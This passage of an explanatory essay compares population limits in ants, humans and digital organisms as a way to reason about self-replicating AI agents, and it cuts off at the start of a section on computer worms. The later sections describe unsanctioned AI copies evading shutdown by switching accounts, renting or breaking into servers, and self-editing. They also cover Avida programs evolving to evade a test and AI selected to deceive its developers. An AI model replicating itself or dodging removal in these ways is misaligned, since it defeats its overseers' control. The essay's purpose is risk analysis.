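### The damage to native species

In Rice Canyon in southern California, the number of native ant species fell from 23 to two in eight years, according to the University of Illinois' *Ant Attack* (2008). *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* cites declines of more than 90% in native ant abundance elsewhere. McDonald reported in 2000 that coastal horned lizards, which eat the larger native ants, had declined by half in recent years.

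After the native ants of Rice Canyon were gone, the Argentine ants switched to food lower in the food chain. Like the chytrid fungus, they could wipe out what they lived on and survive on something else.

### The limits that remained

Cold, very dry and very humid conditions restrict the ants' range. In California they do best along the damp coast. People have extended the ants' range by irrigating gardens in places that would otherwise be too dry.

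Fighting also resumes wherever two supercolonies meet. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* reports that the world's introduced Argentine ant supercolonies go back to at least seven separate foundings. The dominant ones in Europe, California and Japan probably share a single origin, and their workers do not attack each other. Near San Diego, where this lineage borders on rivals, fighting kills over a million ants a month, but the Californian part of the lineage alone spans 1,000 kilometres and might contain a trillion ants (Moffett, 2019). If both figures are roughly right, the fighting kills about one ant in a million each month, so it sets the supercolony's boundary but has almost no effect on its total numbers.

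In theory, cheating could also limit supercolonies. Workers in a supercolony raise young that are not their relatives, so a mutation that made more larvae develop into queens and fewer into workers could spread until the colony failed. In the native range, neighbouring supercolonies can take over the land of one that fails. A supercolony that covers a whole coast has few such neighbours, so Pedersen and colleagues expect the giant ones to be unstable over evolutionary time. Their collapse could be very slow, as the Californian ants have been there for more than a century.

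### The collapse in New Zealand

Biologists first detected Argentine ants in New Zealand in 1990. A 2002 estimate put the cost at NZ$68 million a year if the ants filled their potential range, according to the Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand*. About twenty years after the first detection, Meghan Cooling and colleagues revisited 150 sites with recorded infestations and found that the ants were gone from 40% of them. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* reports that many of the surviving populations had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two nests.

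Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, estimates that a population survived for 14.1 years on average (95% interval 12.9 to 15.3), and a few years longer where the weather was warmer and drier. In Auckland, the ant communities at formerly invaded sites were indistinguishable from those at sites that were never invaded. This supports the ceiling argument, since the resident ants recovered without human help. They could do so because native ants had survived nearby.

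Other New Zealand scientists disputed the result within days. In Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011), Darren Ward argued that the nests had probably moved, that householders and pest controllers had poisoned some of them, and that surveyors have only a 50–60% chance of finding the ants where they are present. The last point alone could explain the result, because at a 60% detection rate surveyors would find ants at about 60% of all sites even if every population were still there.

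The detection rate depends on the method, however. Ward's colleague Stanley puts it at 89.5% for visual searches of urban reserves. At that rate, about a third of the populations had really disappeared. The true share may be lower, because small remnants are harder to find than thriving infestations. But missed nests cannot explain why so many of the populations that Cooling's team found had shrunk.

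Later work has not settled the matter. *Site occupancy and detection probability of Argentine ant populations* (2013) compared 175 Auckland sites between 2002 and 2007 and found that the occupied sites shifted, which is consistent with local extinction as well as movement. Nobody seems to have repeated the national survey on the same scale. *Historical resurvey indicates no decline in Argentine ant site occupancy* (Menke and Holway, 2020) found no collapse in coastal southern California. Of 95 urban sites checked there in two successive years, 92 gave the same result both times. Collapse is therefore not usual for the species, and New Zealand may simply be near the edge of the climate it can tolerate.

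The cause is also unknown. Cooling's group suspected a disease, and the ants may also have used up their prey. Once a decline starts, it could reinforce itself. Argentine ants outcompete their rivals through numbers, so a smaller colony loses food to those rivals and shrinks further. This would be an Allee effect, which can harm a population that relies on cooperation in large numbers once something else has made it small.

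### Does uniformity expose the whole population to disease?

The New Zealand ants probably descend from a single nest that came by way of Australia. In a university press release, *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally, saving millions in control* (2011), the researchers suggested that the ants' lack of genetic diversity might make them more susceptible to disease. They had not identified a disease that was killing the ants.

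A supercolony could be vulnerable to disease for two reasons. If its members are genetically alike, an infection that overcomes one ant's defences will probably overcome the others' too. Workers also move freely between nests, so they can carry an infection between areas that hostile colonies would have kept separate. This second risk would exist even if the ants were genetically varied.

The best evidence that disease can destroy a supercolony comes from the tawny crazy ant, another South American invader that forms supercolonies in the United States. *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect* reports long-term studies in which a single-celled parasite drove populations to local extinction. The researchers then used the parasite to eliminate two large populations. These collapses don't show that uniformity made the ants vulnerable, since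 free movement between nests might have been enough.

Evidence about diversity itself is more indirect. In experiments, honeybee colonies with more genetically varied workers had fewer severe infections. *Genetic diversity is positively associated with fine-scale momentary abundance* reports that another invasive ant species was more numerous where it was more genetically diverse, but this may be because larger populations tend to keep more of their diversity.

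The main evidence that a uniform population can last comes from California, where the ants are among the least diverse ever measured, mix over hundreds of kilometres, and have persisted for over a century. It is plausible that uniformity raises the risk from disease, and some experiments on insects support this, but the claim that it caused the decline of the New Zealand ants is a guess. Neither claim predicts when a uniform population will fail, so it would be unwise to count on a shared weakness, in ants or in identical AI copies, to end an invasion before it does serious harm.

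## Human populations: a planning species that raised its own ceiling

Many animals alter their surroundings, as beavers do when they dam a stream, but humans are the only well-documented replicator that works out what is limiting its numbers, changes it on purpose and teaches others how. In some dry parts of California, most of the people who water gardens could not live there without canals that bring water from elsewhere. Argentine ants can live in those places only because of the watered gardens.

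### From four million people to eight billion

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles estimates of world population over a million years. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, about 4 million people lived by hunting and gathering. The growth rates and doubling times below follow from Kremer's figures.

| Period | Population at start and end | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
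|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 0.04% | 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 million to 545 million | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1600 to 1900 | 545 million to 1.6 billion | 0.36% | 190 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.6 billion to 2.5 billion | 0.87% | 79 years |
| 1950 to 1990 | 2.5 billion to 5.3 billion | 1.9% | 37 years |

The population has since passed 8 billion. Under the logistic equation with a fixed ceiling, growth per head can only slow as numbers rise, but human growth per head became about fifty times faster.

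People now take a large share of what land plants produce. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) estimates that this share rose from 13% of potential plant growth in 1910 to 25% in 2005. The estimate includes the plant matter that people harvest, burn or feed to grazing livestock, and the growth lost when fields and towns replace wild vegetation. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) estimates 19% for 2020, but it uses different methods, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. On cropland alone, the share was 68%.

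The change among mammals is larger. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while humans and domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works. *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (Our World in Data, 2025) reports that humans and livestock make up 98% of land mammals by weight.

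Humans took over the wild animals' share of land mammal biomass and also raised the total. Our World in Data estimates the biomass of all land mammals 100,000 years ago at about 120 million tonnes, a fraction of today's total. Estimates for a time that distant are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that people who repeat them usually ignore the uncertainty.

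### Cohen's model of a ceiling that moves

In 1995 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen proposed a pair of equations for a population that changes its own ceiling. Miller, in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, a university worksheet, sets them out:

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c · dP/dt

P is the population and K is the ceiling. The first equation resembles the logistic equation, but growth per person depends on the number of free places, K − P, rather than the fraction of the ceiling that is free, so the constant r has different units. In the second equation, each additional person changes the ceiling by c places. Cohen named c after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century philosopher who expected human ingenuity to solve the problems of growing populations.

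If the population starts at P₀ and the ceiling at K₀, the second equation gives K = K₀ + c(P − P₀). Subtracting P from both sides gives the number of free places:

K − P = (K₀ − P₀) + (c − 1)(P − P₀)

Each newcomer fills one place and creates c new ones. Suppose 500 people live in a valley that can support 1,000, which leaves 500 free places.

- If c is below 1, every newcomer leaves fewer free places than before. Growth per person falls, and the population levels off at P₀ + (K₀ − P₀)/(1 − c). That is 1,500 people if c is 0.5, and 5,500 if c is 0.9.
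- If c equals 1, there are always 500 free places. Growth per person stays constant, so the population grows exponentially.
- If c is above 1, the free places multiply. At c = 1.5 there are 750 of them by the time the population reaches 1,000. Growth per person keeps rising, which makes growth faster than exponential, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In reality c would have to fall before then.

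How fast the population grows depends on how Cohen wrote the first equation. If growth per person depends on the free share of the ceiling, as in the standard logistic, the population grows by a roughly constant number of people each year when c = 1 and exponentially when c is above 1. Either way, it never levels off as long as each additional person raises the ceiling by at least one.

Cohen thought c would change over time. In a later version of the model, c equals 3.7 billion divided by the population, so it is above 1 until there are 3.7 billion people and below 1 afterwards. The simulation begins in AD 1 with 252 million people and room for only 789,000 more. The population barely grows for centuries, then growth accelerates. The growth rate peaks at 3.7 billion people, a number the world reached around 1970. With these values, the simulated population levels off at about 15.5 billion.

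The match with history is a weak test of the model, because Cohen chose the 3.7 billion to fit the curve. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, also points out that the model's ceiling can rise but never fall. Stutz's version adds costs of consumption that grow faster than the population.

### How nitrogen fertilizer raised the ceiling

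Every protein contains nitrogen, so crops cannot grow without it. Air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs too tightly for plants to use. Until the twentieth century, farmers relied on manure, a few mined deposits such as Chilean nitrate, and bacteria that split these pairs, often in the roots of beans and clover. A farmer who wanted more nitrogen usually had to plant a field with clover instead of wheat for a season. This was the kind of resource limit that ecologists describe in wild populations.

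In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat harvests would fall short within decades unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber did so in a laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF opened the first factory in 1913. The process forces nitrogen and hydrogen together over an iron catalyst, at several hundred degrees and around 200 times normal air pressure:

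N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The product is ammonia, which factories turn into fertilizers such as urea. Most of the hydrogen comes from natural gas, so the method relies on fossil fuel instead of a scarce form of nitrogen.

Researchers estimate how many people synthetic nitrogen feeds by comparing actual harvests with what the same land could yield on nitrogen from other sources. Common estimates, including one by the geographer Vaclav Smil, are between 40% and 50% of humanity, or 3.2 to 4 billion of 8 billion people. These estimates assume present diets and farming methods. If people ate less meat and planted more beans, fewer would depend on synthetic nitrogen.

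According to Krausmann's data, the population grew by 274% between 1910 and 2005 while cropland grew from 7 to 13 million square kilometres, so each square kilometre of cropland came to support about twice as many people. Irrigation, better crop varieties and tractors contributed to this increase along with fertilizer. In Austria, draft animals ate the produce of 15–20% of all farmland before tractors replaced them.

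The higher ceiling would fall within a few harvests if the ammonia factories stopped. Fertilizer that washes off fields also pollutes rivers and coasts. According to Krausmann and colleagues, humans have doubled the amount of reactive nitrogen in the environment.

### Kremer's test

Haber and Bosch's process helped farmers all over the world, and using it in one place did not stop anyone from using it elsewhere. Kremer based a theory of population growth on this property of ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

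The theory has two parts. First, the growth rate of technology is gP, where P is the population and g measures how inventive each person is. Second, people multiply until income per head falls back to a fixed level. If land's share of output is s, a 1% improvement in technology then supports 1/s percent more people, or about 3% when s is a third. Together these give:

(1/P) · dP/dt = gP/s

Growth per person should therefore rise in proportion to the number of people, as it does at high populations in Cohen's model when c is above 1. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) independently supports the second part, finding that better technology before industrialisation led to larger populations but not to much richer ones.

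Kremer compared population size with the growth rate that followed in 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he gave more weight to longer periods, the slope barely changed, but the share of variation accounted for fell to 62%.

A second test used regions that lost contact with each other when rising seas flooded land bridges around 10,000 BC. Larger regions began with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died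 out. Kremer calculated that if population made no difference, there would be a 1 in 120 chance that the five regions' technology levels would match the order of their size.

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the five regions also differ in climate, soil and native crops, which the comparison doesn't control for. The fitted model predicts only about a sixth of the density that Kremer's table gives for the Americas.

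The population data are a more serious weakness. Estimates for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and most of the later ones come from a single 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer recognised that McEvedy and Jones's theories could have shaped their guesses, but argued that they expected sudden rises followed by plateaus, which would have biased the estimates against his result. Three other data sets gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, but agreement between long-run series is weaker confirmation than it looks because they often share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison's figures draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all dates before 1500.

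The broad pattern holds despite these problems, since no plausible error would make prehistoric growth as fast as modern growth. It is less certain whether larger populations caused the acceleration. Anything else that sped up over the same millennia, such as trade or writing, could have contributed.

Three engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and extended it into the future, where it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual world population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

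### Millennia of waiting, local collapses and lost species

Defenders of the ceiling argument can reply that humans took a very long time to raise their ceiling. From 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC the population grew by less than 0.00073% a year, so it would have taken at least 95,000 years to double. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* observes that technology advanced very little over tens of millennia, even if modern human brains are only 40,000 years old. Human intelligence alone evidently did not raise the ceiling quickly. That also took large numbers of people, accumulated knowledge and, later, organised science. Once those existed, getting from Crookes's warning to a working ammonia factory took 15 years.

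A rising world population did not protect particular places either. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people. China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the thirteenth century, when the Mongols conquered it, and from 160 million to 140 million around the fall of the Ming dynasty. World population dipped from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, then reached 425 million by 1500. The survivors still had farms, tools and know-how, so they were refilling places that already existed, whereas Flinders Island had nobody left to do so.

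Much of the harm from human growth fell on other species. *Circling the drain* counts nearly 700 vertebrate species that have died out, at least in the wild, over the past 520 years, and many smaller animals must have vanished unrecorded. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* puts the present extinction rate at 100 to 1,000 times the natural rate. These species died out while the human population was still growing, so whatever finally limits it will come too late to save them.

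### Why growth slowed after the 1960s

In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) found that the human population's growth rate rose with population size until the late 1940s, peaked in 1962–63 and has fallen since. The decline is close to a straight line when plotted against population size. Extending that line to zero growth gives a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people, reached between 2067 and 2076.

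Famine did not cause this decline, although it looks like a logistic curve approaching its ceiling. Life expectancy rose throughout, while birth rates fell. Kremer argues that people have fewer children as they grow richer, partly because parents with more education and higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising a child. The straight line is poor evidence of a physical limit at 12 billion, because it would look the same if people everywhere had come to want smaller families.

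Bradshaw and colleagues think the environment may still limit the human population. They argue that fossil fuels have let humanity live off nonrenewable stocks, and that a sustainable population would be about 2.5 billion. They get that number from the peak growth rate between 1800 and 1949, which does not measure what the land can supply. A second calculation gives 2.35 billion, but it assumes that people should use only half of what the Earth regenerates each year. If people used all of it, the same calculation would give 4.7 billion.

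Nobody knows how many people Earth can support. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a review of 94 estimates, which range from 650 million to 288 billion depending mostly on the technology assumed. If the pessimists are right, humans have still managed to exceed the limit by several billion people and stay above it for more than half a century.

The slowdown in human population growth gives little reason to expect other replicators to slow down. It happened because people want things besides children and can choose how many to have. Growth in a population of AI agents would slow for a similar reason only if the agents had goals that more copies would not help them achieve.

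### The premise that fails

Human population growth is a counterexample to the claim that a replicator's environment caps it at a fixed level. The human ceiling rose about 2,000-fold in 12,000 years, on the same planet, because people changed what the planet could supply. Humans still fit the weaker claim that every replicator meets limits, since the tools and knowledge of any given time could feed only so many people.

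AI agents may not be able to raise their own ceiling as humans did. Humans had bodies, land and no rival able to stop them, whereas AI copies would need chips and power stations that people own. People are also adding to the supply of AI chips for their own reasons, so the limit set by chips is rising without any effort by the copies. Kremer's mechanism depends on many minds having different ideas, but a thousand copies of one model may keep producing the same idea.

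Growth speed is a separate problem. The human population cannot grow much faster than 3% a year, and even at the fastest pace so far, inventors had more than ten years to find ways to support each additional billion people. A population of AI copies that doubled every three days would within weeks fill the computers it could reach, long before anyone, human or AI, could build a new chip factory.

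## Digital organisms: Tierra, Avida and evolution among programs

Humans raised the limit on their population by working out what caused it. A population can also get past a limit without anyone understanding it, if some members happen to differ in a useful way and their offspring inherit the difference. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics this way. Since about 1990, biologists have studied the same process in digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves imperfectly inside a computer. The experimenters can record every birth, death and copying error, but they also decide how much memory there is and which programs die.

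### How Tierra works

The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known of these systems, Tierra, at the University of Delaware. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, treats memory as the organisms' living space and processor time as their energy. A run goes like this:

1. Ray places one hand-written program, the ancestor, in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The ancestor is 80 instructions long.
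2. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a free block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The first round takes 839 steps and later ones take 813. The offspring then gets a simulated processor of its own.
3. A scheduler, the "slicer", gives each program a short turn of processor time in rotation.
4. Tierra makes random errors. It alters about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which turns one instruction into another. It also alters bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate.
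5. Once programs fill about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts to delete them. Newborn programs join the back of its queue, and programs whose instructions fail move towards the front, so old and faulty programs usually go first.

The memory fills with about 375 programs by the time Tierra has executed 400,000 instructions, and it stays about 80% full for the rest of the run. All the programs share one real processor, so each new program slows the others. The number of births per million instructions therefore stays roughly the same however many programs there are, and the population grows linearly instead of exponentially until the memory fills.

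### Parasites, resistant hosts and cheaters

Ray gave the ancestor only the ability to copy itself. Within a few million instructions, or around ten generations, shorter programs appeared that could not copy themselves. A single altered bit could produce one by changing the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The new program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and passed on only those 45.

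Tierra prevents programs from overwriting each other, but it lets them run each other's code. The 45-instruction program used the copying routine of any full-length program nearby. It had less to copy, so it outcompeted its host for space. Other kinds followed:

| Length in instructions | Kind | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Runs its own copying routine |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
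| 79 | Resistant host | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| 51 | Second parasite | Persists alongside the resistant host |
| 80 | Hyperparasite | Copies itself, and also takes over the processors of parasites that use its routine |
| 61 | Social program | Copies itself only when a similar program is next to it |
| 27 | Cheater | Sits between two social programs and captures the processor as it passes from one to the other |

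The supply of hosts limited the parasites. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a host's copying routine to use it. The errors from their failed attempts moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations then rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do in simple ecological models.

Hyperparasites ended this cycle. They differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite used their copying routine, they never returned control to it, and the parasite's processor made more hyperparasites from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which the social programs evolved and spread until cheaters invaded.

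Parasites also kept rarer hosts from disappearing. Ray started a population with hosts of 20 different lengths and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths were left. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's.

Two populations died out completely after long runs, because their programs had grown too long to copy accurately. If u is the chance of an error per instruction and L is the length of the program, the share of offspring without any copying error is:

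Q = (1 − u)ᴸ

At Tierra's copying error rates, 92% to 97% of an 80-instruction program's offspring are perfect copies. At 1,400 instructions, the share falls to between 25% and 57%. If every error were fatal, a population could persist only while R × Q stayed above 1, where R is the reproduction number with perfect copying and Q is the share of offspring copied perfectly. Both populations collapsed soon after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the error rate as the programs grew.

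### Tierra on a network of computers

Ray ran Tierra only on a simulated computer, partly for safety. Self-copying programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate, but Tierra's organisms were only data to the real computer.

The original system also had a scientific drawback. Ray's *Evolution of Complexity* reports that every run changed for a long period and then settled into permanent stasis. Ray hoped that a larger and more varied environment would prevent this, and in the late 1990s he connected about 150 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. *Network Tierra* explains that programs could send their offspring only to machines where somebody had installed Tierra. The software ran at low priority and paused for ten minutes whenever the machine's user touched the keyboard or mouse. Ray (1998) found that over 48 hours 37% of 148 machines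 were asleep, and that speeds varied widely among the others. A program that moved to a sleeping machine died.

Earlier Tierra programs had evolved to be small and to reproduce only on their own machine. To prevent that, Ray added an "apocalypse" that killed everything on a machine at random intervals, so only programs that moved to other machines could survive.

The new ancestor ran two kinds of component side by side. One kind copied the program, and the other checked the speed and crowding of other machines to choose where to send offspring. At first a software bug hid about 90% of the network from the checking components, and natural selection usually removed them within a day, leaving a simpler program that moved at random. After Ray fixed the bug, the checking components persisted indefinitely. The benefit of knowing where processor time was free outweighed the burden of the extra code,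 provided that the information was accurate.

Complexity increased only modestly. No new kinds of component evolved at first, but later the checking components split into two kinds with different tasks, raising the total from two to three.

### Avida: limited resources and an evaded test

Avida, which appeared a few years after Tierra, places each program in its own cell of a two-dimensional grid. Programs earn extra processor time by solving logic problems. If the reward never runs out, the best solver tends to take over. Researchers can instead attach a limited resource to each problem, so that the reward shrinks as more programs draw on it. A program that solves a neglected problem then does well because few others draw on the same resource.

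Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria used limited resources of this kind in *Evolution of Stable Ecosystems in Populations of Digital Organisms* (2002) and found that different specialists could evolve from one ancestor and coexist. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues varied the supply while keeping population size fixed, and found the most species at an intermediate supply. Specialists get too little reward from very scarce resources to survive, and being rare is no longer an advantage when resources are very plentiful.

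Even when species coexisted, they changed over time. Olson (2013), in *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought*, let Avida populations evolve for roughly 60,000 generations, recorded the species, and then let them evolve for roughly 60,000 more. By the end, the species had changed drastically.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes compiled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes Ofria's attempt to stop Avida programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then started to rise again.

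The test environment gave programs different inputs from the main one, and the surviving programs did not reproduce when they received the test inputs. Ofria made the inputs match, but copying speeds rose again. Some programs had evolved to use random inputs to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performs these tasks half the time has an even chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it can then reproduce faster than its parent did.

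None of these programs could plan or know that a test existed. Ofria's rule removed every fast program it detected, so the only fast programs left were those it missed.

### Replicators from random code, and programs written by language models

Ray and the developers of Avida wrote their first organisms by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with random programs, none of which could copy itself. In the main system, the computer repeatedly picks two 64-character programs, joins them, runs the result and separates them. The programs can rewrite themselves and each other while they run. Self-copying programs tended to arise and take over, although nothing in the system rewarded copying.

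A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that self-copying programs arise even more easily. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for such programs and found that the first one appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when the programs were completely random. However, when half of the characters in each random program were working commands, one in every 450,000 programs could copy itself, so replicators could be found without interaction between programs. They did need interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined copied pieces of code beyond a set limit, replicators still appeared but did not take over, much as an introduced species can arrive in a habitat without establishing itself there.

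Language models can now take the place of random mutation. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used Core War, a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors try to crash each other in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. They asked the model GPT-4.1 mini to write warriors and then to modify them, and kept the ones that fought best. (In 2025 Dharna, Lu and Clune had used language models in a similar way to write opponents for a chase game.)

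A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors on average. After 1,000 rounds of modification against each opponent, the evolved warriors together beat 89.1% of the human-written warriors. Most were specialists, and a typical one beat or drew with only 27.9%. Kumar and colleagues then made each new warrior fight all its predecessors, which produced more versatile programs. One of the evolved warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones.

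Separate runs produced warriors that behaved more and more alike, even though their code stayed different. The best ones tended to start many parallel processes, because an opponent has to stop every one to win. Selection added a great deal to what the language model could do alone. However, Kumar's team decided which warriors to keep, and the warriors could not leave the game.

### Which limits came from the experimenter

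Ray chose the population limit in Tierra. Nothing died until the memory was about 80% full, so parasites could not keep the population below that level in the way that predators sometimes limit their prey. They only changed which programs filled the memory. In Avida, the number of cells in the grid sets the limit, and competition for resources determines how many kinds of program share the grid.

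Ecology did limit particular kinds of program. Parasites declined when hosts became rare, and Avida's specialists could not become more common than their resource allowed. These results support the view that replicators compete with and exploit each other even in software. But they are little help in estimating how high a ceiling would be outside a laboratory, since in each case somebody chose it in advance. The two populations that died of copying errors come closest to an internal limit, but Ray had set the error rate.

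The programs differed in how far they could get around these limits. Tierra's programs had no instruction that could enlarge the memory, so they could not have evolved a way to get more of it. Those on the network could find idle machines, but only among the ones Ray had provided. Avida's programs got around a rule about which of them should die. An AI agent that can rent a server or break into one can expand beyond the machines it was given, which none of these organisms could do.

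### Exact copying and self-editing

Natural selection needs differences that offspring inherit. Suppose a share p of a population belongs to a variant whose growth rate is higher than everyone else's by s. The variant's share changes at the rate:

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

If the population has no variants, p is 0 and nothing changes, however harsh the conditions are. A population of AI agents could easily begin that way, because a computer can copy a terabyte of weights without a single error and confirm the result by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Two copies of a model may still behave differently, because they receive different tasks and the model picks words partly at random. But if a copy survives through a lucky choice of words, its own copies are no more likely to make that choice.

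Variation returns when agents change something that their successors receive, such as their program, instructions or notes. A laboratory AI worm has already edited itself. An agent might also switch to a newer model or adopt instructions from another agent. Similar mixing occurred in Tierra. Once its populations were complex enough, evolution continued even without random errors, because the parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between programs.

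A single inherited edit can rescue a declining population. In the earlier example, defenders shut copies down at a rate of 24% a day, slightly faster than the copies add new ones, so a population of 10,000 shrinks by roughly 1% a day. Suppose one copy writes itself a note to change accounts more often, which halves its removal rate, and its offspring inherit the note. The new line has an R of 1.9 and about a 48% chance of surviving its early days. If it survives, it will be as large as the rest of the population after about 11 weeks and then double every six days.

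Edits like this need not be random. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could pass on what they learn during their lives and improve themselves by design, neither of which is possible through genes. The biologist Rob Brooks, in an article republished by Stuff, compares this to the way bacteria take up useful genes from other species. A language model could identify an ability it lacks and then find code that provides it.

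Agents might also choose to prevent variation. An agent that wants its copies to keep its goals could lock the file that contains those goals and compare checksums after each transfer. That would slow any drift towards selfish behaviour, but it would also leave every copy with the same weaknesses, like the ants of a genetically uniform supercolony.

### Domesticated or feral

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection is already likely to act on AI. Many developers produce differing systems, new systems inherit much from earlier ones, and companies and armies under competitive pressure adopt whichever systems spread and perform best. Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems that preserve themselves, gather resources and seek power, whether or not anyone wants those traits.

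The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that selection does not always make creatures selfish. They compare AI development to the domestication of dogs. Breeders decided which dogs reproduced and removed those that attacked people. AI developers likewise choose which models to keep and build on, and can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. But they agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, they could be a grave danger.

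In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral. The two sides agree on the categories and mostly dispute how safe breeding is and how close AI has come to going feral.

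Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give two reasons why breeding could fail. First, AI developers select for intelligence, which could make a system better at deceiving them, whereas the traits animal breeders selected for, such as wool and milk, did not make sheep and cows harder to control. Second, any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Ofria's experiment is a small, clear example of the second problem, but it is weaker evidence about commercial AI, because passing a company's tests does not by itself let a model reproduce.

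Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that testers can only observe how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Much of their case rests on precaution, since the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows the timescale. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say regulators need a measurable line between them.

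The domestication argument explains why the models that companies sell may stay docile, but it offers little reassurance about agents that copy themselves without permission. A runaway population of such agents is the feral case, which Boudry and Friederich themselves consider dangerous. Evolution may not have time to matter in a first outbreak, however, because ten copies become a million in about 17 doublings. Parasites evolved in Tierra in only about ten generations, but Ray had designed its language so that programs could survive random changes. Over so few generations, the agents' deliberate edits to themselves would probably matter more than accidental changes.

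A comment on Boudry's newsletter points out that computer viruses and worms have been spreading and mutating since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not taken over the internet. However, Ray noted in 1991 that such programs could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Human programmers have written most new versions of viruses and worms. Their history is therefore good evidence about what stops replicators that cannot adapt by themselves, but much weaker evidence about replicators that can.

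## Computer worms: how outbreaks grew, saturated and ended

A computer worm is a program that spreads between machines over a network without human help. A virus, in the narrower sense, relies on people to share an infected file or disk. Researchers have recorded some worm outbreaks minute by minute, so they can compare the logistic equation with these outbreaks more closely than ecologists can with most invasions.

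### Code Red and the logistic curve

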